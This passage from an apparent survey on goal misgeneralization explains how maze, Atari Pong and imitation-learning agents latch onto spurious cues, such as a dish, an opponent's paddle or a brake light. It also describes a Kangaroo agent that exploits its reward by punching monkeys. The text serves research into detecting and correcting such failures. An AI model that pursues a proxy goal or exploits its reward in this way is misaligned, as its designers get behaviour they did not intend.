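With a single dish grid, ordinary training mostly produced agents that pursued the cheese, even when few training levels separated it from the dish. Extra dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. The mazes, reward and learning algorithm were the same, so this is strong evidence that re-encoding an observation can change the learned goal without adding or removing information.

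A simplified network shows why the copies matter. Suppose that it scores each cell of the maze by adding up weighted grids, with weight *c* for the cheese grid and weight *d* for each of *D* dish grids, and that the mouse goes to the cell with the highest score. While the two objects are in the same cell, training requires only that

c + Dd = 1

If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, and each ends at 1/(D + 1), where D is the number of dish grids. When the objects are later placed in different cells, the cheese's cell scores 1/(D + 1) and the dish's cell scores D/(D + 1). With one dish grid, the scores tie, and training on a few levels that separate the objects can put the cheese ahead. With six, the dish leads by 6/7 to 1/7, so those levels must change the weights much more to put the cheese ahead.

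This network is linear, yet Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased. The results differ because their two features sometimes conflicted in training, so the data contained evidence about how much weight to give each. Here, the cheese and the dish stay together throughout training, so the data contain no such evidence.

By the same reasoning, copying the cheese grid should make an agent more likely to pursue the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this. Doing so would require the designers to identify the intended object in the input, which is easy in a grid world but can be difficult in a camera image.

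### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary to find levels that separate the goals, which is an alternative to changing the observations. The adversary selects levels with high regret, here the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. Reaching the cheese earns one point, reduced by 0.1 percent for each step after the first. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best score is about 0.99, so an agent that goes to a dish elsewhere scores zero and has a regret of about 0.99. If the cheese is on the dish, a dish-seeking agent that takes the shortest path has no regret.

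Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well, because in many mazes the mouse cannot reach the cheese, and the agent scores zero whatever its goal. These unsolvable levels have no regret, since the best possible score is also zero. When the researchers selected for low scores in the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, unsolvable levels made up about 80 percent of the adversary's store, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary training levels. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels.

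The paper tests two ways of finding levels with high regret. The first keeps 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The second also makes small random changes to these levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. If one level separates the cheese from the dish, the second method can produce many similar ones.

Both methods require the best possible score for a level. In a realistic setting, the adversary can estimate this using the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. The researchers also tried an idealised version that calculates the best score exactly. With exact scores, the level-editing method was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of separating levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. Ordinary training needed 1 to 10 percent. Adding dish grids had little effect on the regret-based methods.

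These methods took about twice as long to run, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the dish maze. Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute. When one level in 1,000 separated the objects, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. But when separating levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not achieve what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The practical version was less reliable in the keys-and-chests game. When there are many keys and few chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high score by chance, so its best past score can be far below what is possible. The adversary then underestimates the regret and neglects the levels the agent most needs. In this game, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from past scores. The search also fails if no training level separates the goals, unless edits can create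 one, for example by moving the cheese off the dish.

Hidden information weakens the method too. The main theoretical guarantee assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If two levels look the same but require different actions, some regret is unavoidable. The adversary may then concentrate on levels where regret is high because of missing information, so training does less to improve the agent on other levels. In the yellow-line maze, an adversary might keep choosing levels whose line had vanished from the shrunken image, which would not help the agent learn whether to pursue yellow objects or lines.

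### Agents that follow shape more than colour

Brown and Young compared a wider range of objects and got the opposite result to the yellow-line experiment. Their mazes were eight cells by eight, and the target was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then continued training copies of each agent on eight possible second targets, for a total of 108 agents.

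The tests added another colour, green, and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The agents had never had to choose between these objects in training. Each agent met each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. To check whether the choices were consistent rather than random, they scored every object for each agent using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

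Shape influenced the agents more than colour overall, but individual features differed widely. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one that had learned to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour or shape in the targets, probably because the maze walls were also black.

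Brown and Young then built a small model of how training changes these preferences. It adds up the values of an object's colour and shape, and simulates how reward raises them. They fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Each feature has a fitted strength, which controls how quickly training raises that feature's value.

| Feature of the target | Fitted strength |
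|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The diamond is weaker than both blue and red, so the order does not separate neatly into shapes and colours.

The model also predicts how much an agent will value a new object *x* after training on a goal *g*. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, the ratio is

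V(x) / V(g) = xᵀKg / gᵀKg

Here *x* and *g* are lists of ones and zeros that show which features each object has. *K* is a table of feature strengths and smaller cross-effects, such as how training on red affects the value of crosses. For an agent trained on a red cross, the denominator is 4.52 + 8.88 − 2 × 0.41, or about 12.6. For a blue cross, the numerator is about 7.9, so the agent should value a blue cross 63 percent as much as the red cross.

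| Agent's training target | Value of a blue object with the same shape | Value of a red object with another shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% | Red diamond: 29% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42% | Red cross: 42% |

The first row matches the agent's preference for crosses. The second row is a tie, but the agent strongly preferred red, so the model captures only part of the difference. Overall, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose in 88 percent of cases, again excluding near-ties.

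### Preferences left over from earlier training

One of the agents with two targets learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature earned any reward in the second stage.

Another agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. Training on the cross strengthened its preference for red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new target by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape.

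Brown and Young measured how much this history matters by removing information from their model. A version given only the last target predicted 77 percent of choices correctly, compared with 88 percent for the full model. A version given both targets but not their order reached 87 percent. So the earlier target mattered a good deal, but the order added little on average. Order did matter when the two targets shared a feature. Crosses, for example, often had much less influence if they appeared only in the second target.

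This affects when a designer should change an agent's observations. If an agent has already learned to follow red, making shapes clearer later may have little effect as long as red still leads to the reward. Brown and Young changed the target between stages and kept the encoding the same, so their experiment does not test this directly.

### Why the maze experiments disagree

Object size is probably one reason that agents followed colour in the yellow-line maze but usually followed shape in the later one. Brown and Young drew each cell at 16 by 16 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, which gave the network enough detail to tell a cross from a ring. The yellow line was often four pixels or fewer. Size is not the whole explanation, however, because agents in the simplified yellow-line maze could see the shapes clearly and still tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line.

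The colours also shared channels differently. The yellow gem appears in both channels in which the yellow line was bright, but the red line appears in only one of them. This gives the gem an advantage that has little to do with colour in the everyday sense. Brown and Young used red, green and blue, which occupy one channel each, so they do not overlap.

The background could change this overlap as well. On a black floor, a red cross and a blue cross share no channel. On a white floor, each would appear as a dark cross in the green channel, because neither contains any green. An agent that used this channel could recognise crosses of both colours without learning that colour is irrelevant. Training the same network with the same objects on black and white floors would show how much the background matters.

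The experiments also used different networks and objects. A thin diagonal line may be a weaker feature than a cross, just as a diamond is. The classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues tested preferred colour to shape when the shapes were large enough to see, so not all neural networks prefer shape.

Finally, Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one random seed. The average across many agents is reasonably good evidence that shape tends to outweigh colour in their mazes. But the 100 agents that learned to find the yellow line varied widely in their preferences even though only the seed changed, so another agent trained on the same red diamond might prefer diamonds.

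## The Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle

In the Atari game *Pong*, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth, each moving a paddle up and down one side of the screen. The first to reach 21 points wins, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. Trained agents usually win easily, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that these agents can do so by lining up their paddle with the opponent's instead of with the ball.

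This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, even while the ball is moving towards the agent. The paddle's height therefore follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames and found a correlation of 99.6 percent.

If the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of r, predicting the ball's height from the paddle's gives a typical error of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the ball's height. For r = 0.996, that is about 9 percent of the standard deviation. If the court is 160 pixels tall and the ball is equally likely to be at any height, the typical error is about 4 pixels. A paddle 16 pixels tall extends 8 pixels either side of its centre, so an agent that copied the opponent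 would still hit most balls.

The ball also flickers on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this flickering makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal than the ball. If so, this would be another case of an agent relying on the cue that is easier to extract.

### Objects, relations and an action

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by building agents whose decisions people can inspect. A *concept bottleneck* is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities people can name, such as an object's position or colour. Their agents have two such stages before the choice of action:

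frames → objects → relations → action

An object extractor first turns the last few frames into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. In these experiments, the researchers took most of this information from the game's memory instead of training a network to find the objects.

A fixed set of functions then computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. The designers choose these functions, so every number that reaches the last stage has a known meaning.

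Finally, an action selector uses the relations to choose a move. The researchers trained a small neural network for this with PPO, then converted it into a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. An observer can follow the path through the tree for any frame. In *Skiing*, for example, one agent steered right because the flag on its left was more than 15 pixels away.

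In *Pong*, the agent based its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It learned to do this even though the relations it was given included the distance from its paddle to the ball, which was the right quantity in the right form.

The relations add no information to the list of objects. When the researchers removed them, agents with a neural network did significantly worse in only one of nine Atari games, presumably because the network could compute the relations itself. Decision trees did worse in six. Whether re-encoding an observation helps therefore depends on what the rest of the agent can compute.

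### What importance maps missed

To check whether the agents really depended on the opponent's paddle, as the tree had indicated, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible. It still played as before, so the ball moved in the same way and the best strategy hardly changed. Both the bottleneck agents and ordinary agents that learned from pixels, all trained on the normal game, fell to the level of random play.

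Importance maps, another name for the saliency maps that researchers made of the Sonic agents, had not revealed the problem. For the *Pong* agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing sensibly.

The maps may have been accurate. An agent that copies the opponent needs to track both paddles to match their positions, and it might use the ball for timing. An agent that plays as intended needs to track its own paddle and the ball, and it could use the opponent's position to aim. Both agents would produce maps that highlight the same three objects. In *Sonic*, the maps highlighted a scoreboard that was irrelevant to good play, which at least gave reason for suspicion. When every highlighted object could be relevant, a map cannot show which of them the agent relies on for a particular decision.

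Hiding the opponent is a stronger test because it changes the input and measures the effect. But it also produces images unlike any in training, and a network might fail on them for reasons unrelated to the height of the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a "lazy" opponent, which stays visible but, after returning the ball, does not move until the agent hits it back. While the agent is getting into position, the opponent's paddle shows where the opponent last hit the ball, not where the ball is now. This separates the two cues while keeping both objects on the screen.

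### Deleting the opponent from the input

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the bottleneck agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining them. The retrained agents averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected ones and 16.4 for agents that learned from pixels. The retrained agents could also play against the invisible opponent.

The result against the invisible opponent follows from the observation function, since these agents receive the same input whether or not the opponent is visible. It is more informative that an agent can learn to win without seeing its opponent. According to the researchers, it wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

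The agent can still estimate the deleted cue, the height of the opponent's paddle, from the height of the ball. Deletion worked anyway because the agent could recover this spurious cue only by looking at the ball, which is what the designers wanted it to do. In *Sonic*, by contrast, the agent could use the moving background in place of the masked scoreboard.

Removing the opponent from the agent's input has a drawback that the scores don't reflect. A good player hits the ball to where the opponent isn't, and an agent that cannot see the opponent has to guess where that is. The guess is easy against a program that always follows the ball, but it could be much worse against a person. The researchers also removed colours and several relations from the corrected agents' input, so the small difference between 17.2 and 17.5 does not measure the effect of removing the opponent alone.

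### Masks that leave the opponent visible

A year later, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that agents could avoid the shortcut with the opponent still in view. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), blacks out everything outside a rectangle around each object. The masked image then goes to the same kind of image network that most Atari agents use.

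They compared four versions of the mask with ordinary greyscale pixels and with a plain list of object properties. They trained three agents on each input with PPO, using only the normal game, and all six groups reached a perfect score of 21 in it. The table shows the agents' results against the lazy and invisible opponents. In the column marked "with repeats", the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new one, as it had during training.

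| Input | What it keeps | Lazy opponent | Lazy opponent, with repeats | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | The whole picture in grey | −4.38 | −7.06 | not reported |
| Object masks | The objects' appearance | 20.00 | 12.06 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | White rectangles | 11.25 | 11.56 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | Rectangles shaded by type of object | 8.25 | 2.62 | 21.00 |
| Planes | A separate picture for each type | 12.44 | 16.88 | 21.00 |
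| List of properties | Numbers such as position and size | −21.00 | −19.25 | −20.88 |

All the masks did better than ordinary pixels, with and without repeats. The ranking among the masks is much less certain, since object masks did best without repeats and planes did best with them. The 95 percent interval for binary masks against the lazy opponent ran from −2 to 20, so some of those agents did far better than others.

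The agents with masks still scored 21 when the opponent was invisible, so they did not need to see its paddle. Yet most of them lost points to the lazy opponent. They may have used the paddle as a secondary cue, which misled them only when it was visible and in the wrong place. Alternatively, the lazy opponent may have returned the ball from unusual positions, creating rallies the agents had never practised. An agent that wins every point against a predictable program may have learned a few shots that always work against it, and these could fail against an opponent that moves differently. The invisible opponent plays exactly as before, so testing against it would not expose this weakness.

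The learning algorithm matters too. One agent was trained on ordinary pixels with C51, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average. Without repeats, it scored 18.00 against the lazy opponent, nearly as high as with object masks. With repeats, it scored only 1.25. An agent trained on ordinary pixels evidently does not have to follow the opponent, but a good result under one set of test conditions may not hold under another.

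### Why the most abstract input did worst

The agents that observed a list of object positions lost every point to the lazy opponent, so leaving out scenery, texture and everything else that isn't an object did not prevent shortcuts.

The list leaves out irrelevant details but keeps the spurious cue in *Pong*, because that cue is the position of a real object, the opponent's paddle. The list also makes the cue very easy to use. The opponent's height is a single number, just like the ball's, and subtracting it from the height of the agent's own paddle gives a rule that works almost perfectly in training.

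Blüml and colleagues attribute the masks' success to how close the agent's paddle and the ball are on the screen. Image networks of this kind first combine pixels that are close together. Because the ball bounces off the agent's paddle, the two are often in the same small region, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. This should make it easier for the network to relate the agent's paddle to the ball, whereas a list of numbers has no spatial layout to help it do so.

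The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The agents with ordinary pixels did badly even though they used the same kind of network and the ball was just as close to their paddle, so nearness alone cannot explain the difference between −4.38 and 20.00. Blüml and colleagues attribute it to nearness and masking together, but *Pong* has a nearly empty background, so it isn't obvious what distraction the masks removed. The masks may have helped by making the small ball stand out more against black.

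Agents given the list also received two frames instead of four and used a network without image-processing layers. Any of these differences might have contributed.

A direct test would scramble the pixels of the masked images in the same way in every frame. The images would contain the same information, but the ball would no longer appear near the paddle. If agents trained on the scrambled images followed the opponent, that would support the explanation, but if they still followed the ball, the cause would have to be something else.

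### Making Atari games easier

The *Pong* result left open how many other Atari agents depend on similar shortcuts. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues looked for them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), using HackAtari, a tool that changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. HackAtari creates the lazy opponent by resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

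HackAtari includes 224 variations of 33 games. Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Added difficulty may be enough to explain why an agent does badly on a harder variation, but there must be another reason when it does badly on an easier one.

The researchers tested six algorithms that learn from pixels on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games and could not learn during the tests. Every algorithm did much worse on the variations overall. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played in the study.

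To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited players online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, the correct figure is 128, because 160 people completed the study and the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. That leaves eight or nine people per game.

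People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze.

The study compares changes in performance, not final scores. If M is a player's score and R is the score of random play, the change is

((M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)) / |M_old − R_old|

In *Pong*, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. People averaged −15.2 against the normal opponent and −12.2 against the lazy one. This is an improvement of about 55 percent by this formula, but only three points, and the 95 percent intervals for the two scores overlap widely. The PPO agent fell from 18 to −15, a loss of about 85 percent. It did about as well against the lazy opponent as people did against the normal one.

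Unlike the agents, people could also adapt while playing the variation. They always played the original game first, which gave them up to half an hour of practice. Some of their improvement probably came from practice, but in several games the improvement was probably too large for practice to explain. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the average score doubled from 18 to 36 when the cars stopped moving. The study is good evidence that most of the variations are not harder for people, but it doesn't show how an agent would do if it could also learn for 15 minutes.

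Results against the lazy opponent again depended on the algorithm. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, while IMPALA's fell only from 9 to 6. IMPALA played worse in the normal game but apparently relied less on the opponent's paddle. The researchers suggest that its training method may be responsible, but they did not test this.

### New colours and new behaviour

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues also tested agents with object-based inputs. Colour changes had little effect on most of these agents, but they did much worse in most games where objects behaved differently. The bottleneck agents with decision trees were the most robust, losing less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games.

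The earlier OCCAM experiments show the same pattern within single games. In *River Raid*, the agent flies a jet along a river and loses a life if it hits the bank.

| Game and change | Ordinary pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | List of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, unchanged | 31.8 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| *Freeway*, all cars black | 23.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
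| *River Raid*, unchanged | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 3,934 |
| *River Raid*, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 3,583 |
| *River Raid*, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 3,063 |

Binary masks turn a red car and a black car into the same white rectangle. An agent with this input cannot react to a change in colour, so its resistance to new colours comes from the observation function rather than from anything it learned. Object masks keep the cars' appearance, and agents with these masks did as badly with black cars as agents with ordinary pixels.

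No mask hides the fact that the cars have stopped. The agent needs to see the cars move in the normal game, so a designer could not hide their movement without making the game much harder. Masking is therefore guaranteed to protect an agent only from changes in features it can do without.

The *River Raid* results also show that masking can create a new dependence. The river is part of the background, so the masks hide its banks. In the normal game, agents with masks did as well as those that could see the banks, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that they learned the river's course by playing. But when the river became straight, the agents with masks lost about two-thirds of their score, while agents with ordinary pixels lost 15 percent. The agents with masks could not see where the new river was, and they had learned in training to rely on their knowledge of the old one.

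Something similar may have happened in *Boxing*. When the two boxers swapped starting positions in the HackAtari study, the pixel agents' score fell from 99 to 57, while the binary-mask agents' score fell from 96 to −65. The pixel agents had trained for five times as many frames, so the input may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and lost skills

Because the agents failed on games that were no harder than the originals, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned "misaligned" policies. Added difficulty can't explain the failures, but they don't show that the agents were pursuing a different goal, because an agent can also lose its skills when its input looks unfamiliar.

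*Boxing* is probably an example of lost skill. When the researchers changed the colour of the agent's boxer to red, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, close to the 1 point that random play earns. The simplest explanation is that the agent no longer recognised its own boxer, though an agent competently pursuing some other goal might also score this low. The *Freeway* agents may also have lost skill, as they had never seen a row of stationary cars. It is unclear from their score of zero whether the chicken was waiting for a gap or wandering about.

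In *Kangaroo*, the problem lies in the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and other dangers, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to zero, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. The agent had learned the behaviour that was rewarded, so this is not goal misgeneralization, which requires a reward that is correct in training. Changing what the agent observed would not have fixed the problem. In the earlier work on concept bottlenecks, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues corrected their *Kangaroo* agents by adding a reward for moving towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

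The case for a proxy goal is strongest in *Pong*. The reward is correct, the proxy is specific (staying level with the opponent's paddle), and the decision tree shows that the bottleneck agent computed its distance from that paddle, which it would need to pursue the proxy. The evidence is less direct for agents that learn from pixels. They fail when the opponent is invisible, but they then have no paddle to follow, so the failure doesn't show that they can pursue the proxy competently. A lazy opponent allows a better test because its paddle stays visible. If an agent moves smoothly to the height of the stationary paddle and stays there while the ball goes past, it is following the proxy. If it jitters or drifts to the edge of the screen, it has lost its competence. Both behaviors would produce the same score, so the experimenter has to compare the agent's position with the positions of the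 opponent's paddle and the ball.

Even then, following the opponent's paddle may not be the agent's goal. Staying level with the opponent is a way of hitting the ball, and the agent may still value winning points. Its value estimate might fall as the ball goes past, much as the CoinRun agent's estimate tracked the wall while its policy went right. This would suggest that the agent had learned the wrong method for the right goal. The distinction makes little difference to the score, but it affects the remedy, because an agent whose value estimate still falls when it loses a point might need only a little more training against lazy opponents.

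*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, makes such experiments much faster. It rebuilds more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, so an agent can complete 100 million steps of training from pixels in less than an hour. Designers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting memory, and can vary them during training. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again lost performance under most modifications, including simplifications and sprite changes that did not affect gameplay.

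Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues also warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests of generalisation, because they change the objective or the best strategy. They recommend reporting results separately for changes to appearance, game dynamics and reward. A single average would combine results from changes as different as recolouring the boxer, stopping the cars and removing the monkeys.

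## Imitation learners that mistake the brake light for a reason to brake

The Pong agents learned from points, but engineers often train robots and driving systems by behavioural cloning, on recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of how hiding part of the observation can improve such a system. One network learns to drive from images that show both the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second network of the same design learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the expert's actions accurately, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is on.

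This is an example of *causal confusion*, a learner's reliance on a feature that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them.

### Why the recordings hide the fault

The expert brakes because there is a pedestrian in the road. Braking turns on the light. A moment later the pedestrian is usually still there, so the expert keeps braking. The earlier situation therefore affects both the light and the next action:

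pedestrian → braking → light on

pedestrian → pedestrian still there → more braking

Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*. It makes the light a good predictor of braking, even though switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

Designers usually check a cloned policy on recordings they held back from training. The expert was driving in those recordings too, so the light predicts braking just as well there. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off. The cue in the earlier lamp example failed because the test rooms were different, but this one can fail on the same road because a different driver is in control.

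A network that brakes whenever the brake light is on can make few errors on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the expert brakes ten times for 20 frames each. The network is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it is right in 980 frames. A network that brakes for pedestrians but is wrong in 30 frames scores worse on this recording. On the road, however, the first network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

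### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea by adding a confusing cue to familiar tasks. These were *MountainCar*, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill; *Hopper*, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. The experts were agents they had trained by reinforcement learning.

One group of imitators received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. A comparison group received random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered screen in the Atari games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

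All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the imitators that could not see the previous action approached the expert's reward. The ones that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other imitators but scored lower when they played.

The researchers planted the cue in these experiments, but a record of recent movement can reveal past actions in much the same way. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive from overhead images in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One version also received the car's past positions.

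| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because overfitting would have made its predictions on held-out recordings worse. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 with the history and ±2.55 without), so the size of the difference in collisions is uncertain.

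### Copying the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) studies the most common form of this error. When a driver waits at a red light and sets off on green, the recording shows a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "accelerate". A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one in which the driver sets off, but if it controlled the car, it would wait at the light forever.

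Wen and colleagues expect this *copycat problem* when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can work out past actions from its observations. They tested for it in six simulated robot tasks, giving the imitators joint positions from the two latest frames but no speeds. They trained another network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable the imitator was compared with the expert, the less of the expert's reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started to move.

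Showing the imitator only one frame removes the information about past actions, but it also hides how fast the joints are moving. In five of the six tasks, imitators that saw one frame scored lower on average than those that saw two, though in Hopper the difference was too small to be meaningful.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, previous action suppressed | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
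| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The "suppressed" column shows the remedy Wen and colleagues propose, which keeps both frames in the input but removes the cue inside the network. The first part of the network turns the frames into internal features, and the second part uses those features to choose the action. During training, an adversary is trained to predict the previous action from the features, and the first part is trained to make that prediction fail.

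Removing everything about the previous action would discard useful information, because the right action is often the same as the last one. The researchers therefore also give the adversary the expert's next action as an input. Hiding what the next action already reveals then has no effect on the adversary, so the first part of the network removes only the remaining information about the previous action. The full method also penalises the network for passing on more information than it needs.

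In Hopper, the version without this extra penalty predicted the expert's next action with more than ten times the squared error of the ordinary two-frame imitator (0.0095 compared with 0.0009), yet it earned a reward of 683, compared with the imitator's 293. The method needs no further contact with the expert or the environment, but designers have to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. It also did not yet significantly improve performance when the input was images.

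### Searching for the right features

Analysing the recordings does not always reveal which feature is misleading. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two features the expert used, so correlation alone could not identify the previous action as the false cue. A standard causal test measures what each feature adds once the previous state and action are known. All three features added less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determined the present state. By this test, none of the features would have appeared to influence the expert.

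de Haan and colleagues therefore try out different choices of visible features. If the observation has n features, a list G of n ones and zeros can specify which to show and which to hide. There are 2ⁿ such lists. Training a separate policy for each would be impractical, so they train a single network on all of them:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the observation, and X ⊙ G is the observation with the hidden features set to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. Each training step uses a random G. After training, the designers can select any of the 2ⁿ policies by fixing G.

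They then find the best G in one of two ways. If an expert is available, they run the policies, collect the situations in which the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. The best G is the one whose policy agrees most with the expert's answers. Without an expert, they run the policies in the environment and compare the total reward of each attempt. In the car example, a few attempts at driving would show that policies crash more often when they can see the brake light.

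The number of choices grows very quickly. MountainCar with the added action has three features and eight possible lists. The researchers used 30 features for Pong, which gives about a billion lists, and 50 for UpNDown, which gives about a quadrillion. They therefore assume that each feature contributes separately to a policy's score:

score(G) = b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ

The search then estimates only n + 1 numbers, using linear regression on the attempts so far. It increasingly samples lists that score well under these estimates. The assumption makes the search fast, but it could make the estimates wrong if a feature is useful only in combination with another, such as a position that means little without a speed.

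In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the right features within tens of attempts. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly queries the expert about situations the imitator encounters, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. In Pong and UpNDown, the search by reward matched imitators that had never seen the added symbol. Querying the expert did not work in the Atari games, and the researchers suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

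The method also assumes that the features are *disentangled*, meaning that each number describes a separate aspect of the scene. If one number mixes the brake light with the pedestrian, hiding the light also hides the pedestrian. For images, de Haan and colleagues trained another network to compress each frame into separate features, which lowered scores somewhat even without the false cue. To test the assumption, they mixed the three MountainCar features with a fixed rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched by reward and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert. Wen and colleagues later tried the method on their robot tasks. It earned 145 in Hopper, less than an imitator with one frame, which they attribute to the method's failure to learn disentangled features.

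Even a perfect search finds only what caused the expert's actions, and the expert may itself have relied on a spurious cue. In Pong, the search kept the ball and both paddles and discarded the added symbol. The expert was an agent trained with PPO, and Delfosse and colleagues found that such agents can depend on the opponent's paddle. If this expert did, the opponent's paddle really did cause its actions, and a faithful imitator would learn the same shortcut.

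### Changing the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for misleading features without using rewards or querying the expert. They start the expert from many random states and examine the first few moments of each recording. At the start, the expert has not yet acted, so a brake light can't reflect an earlier response to the road.

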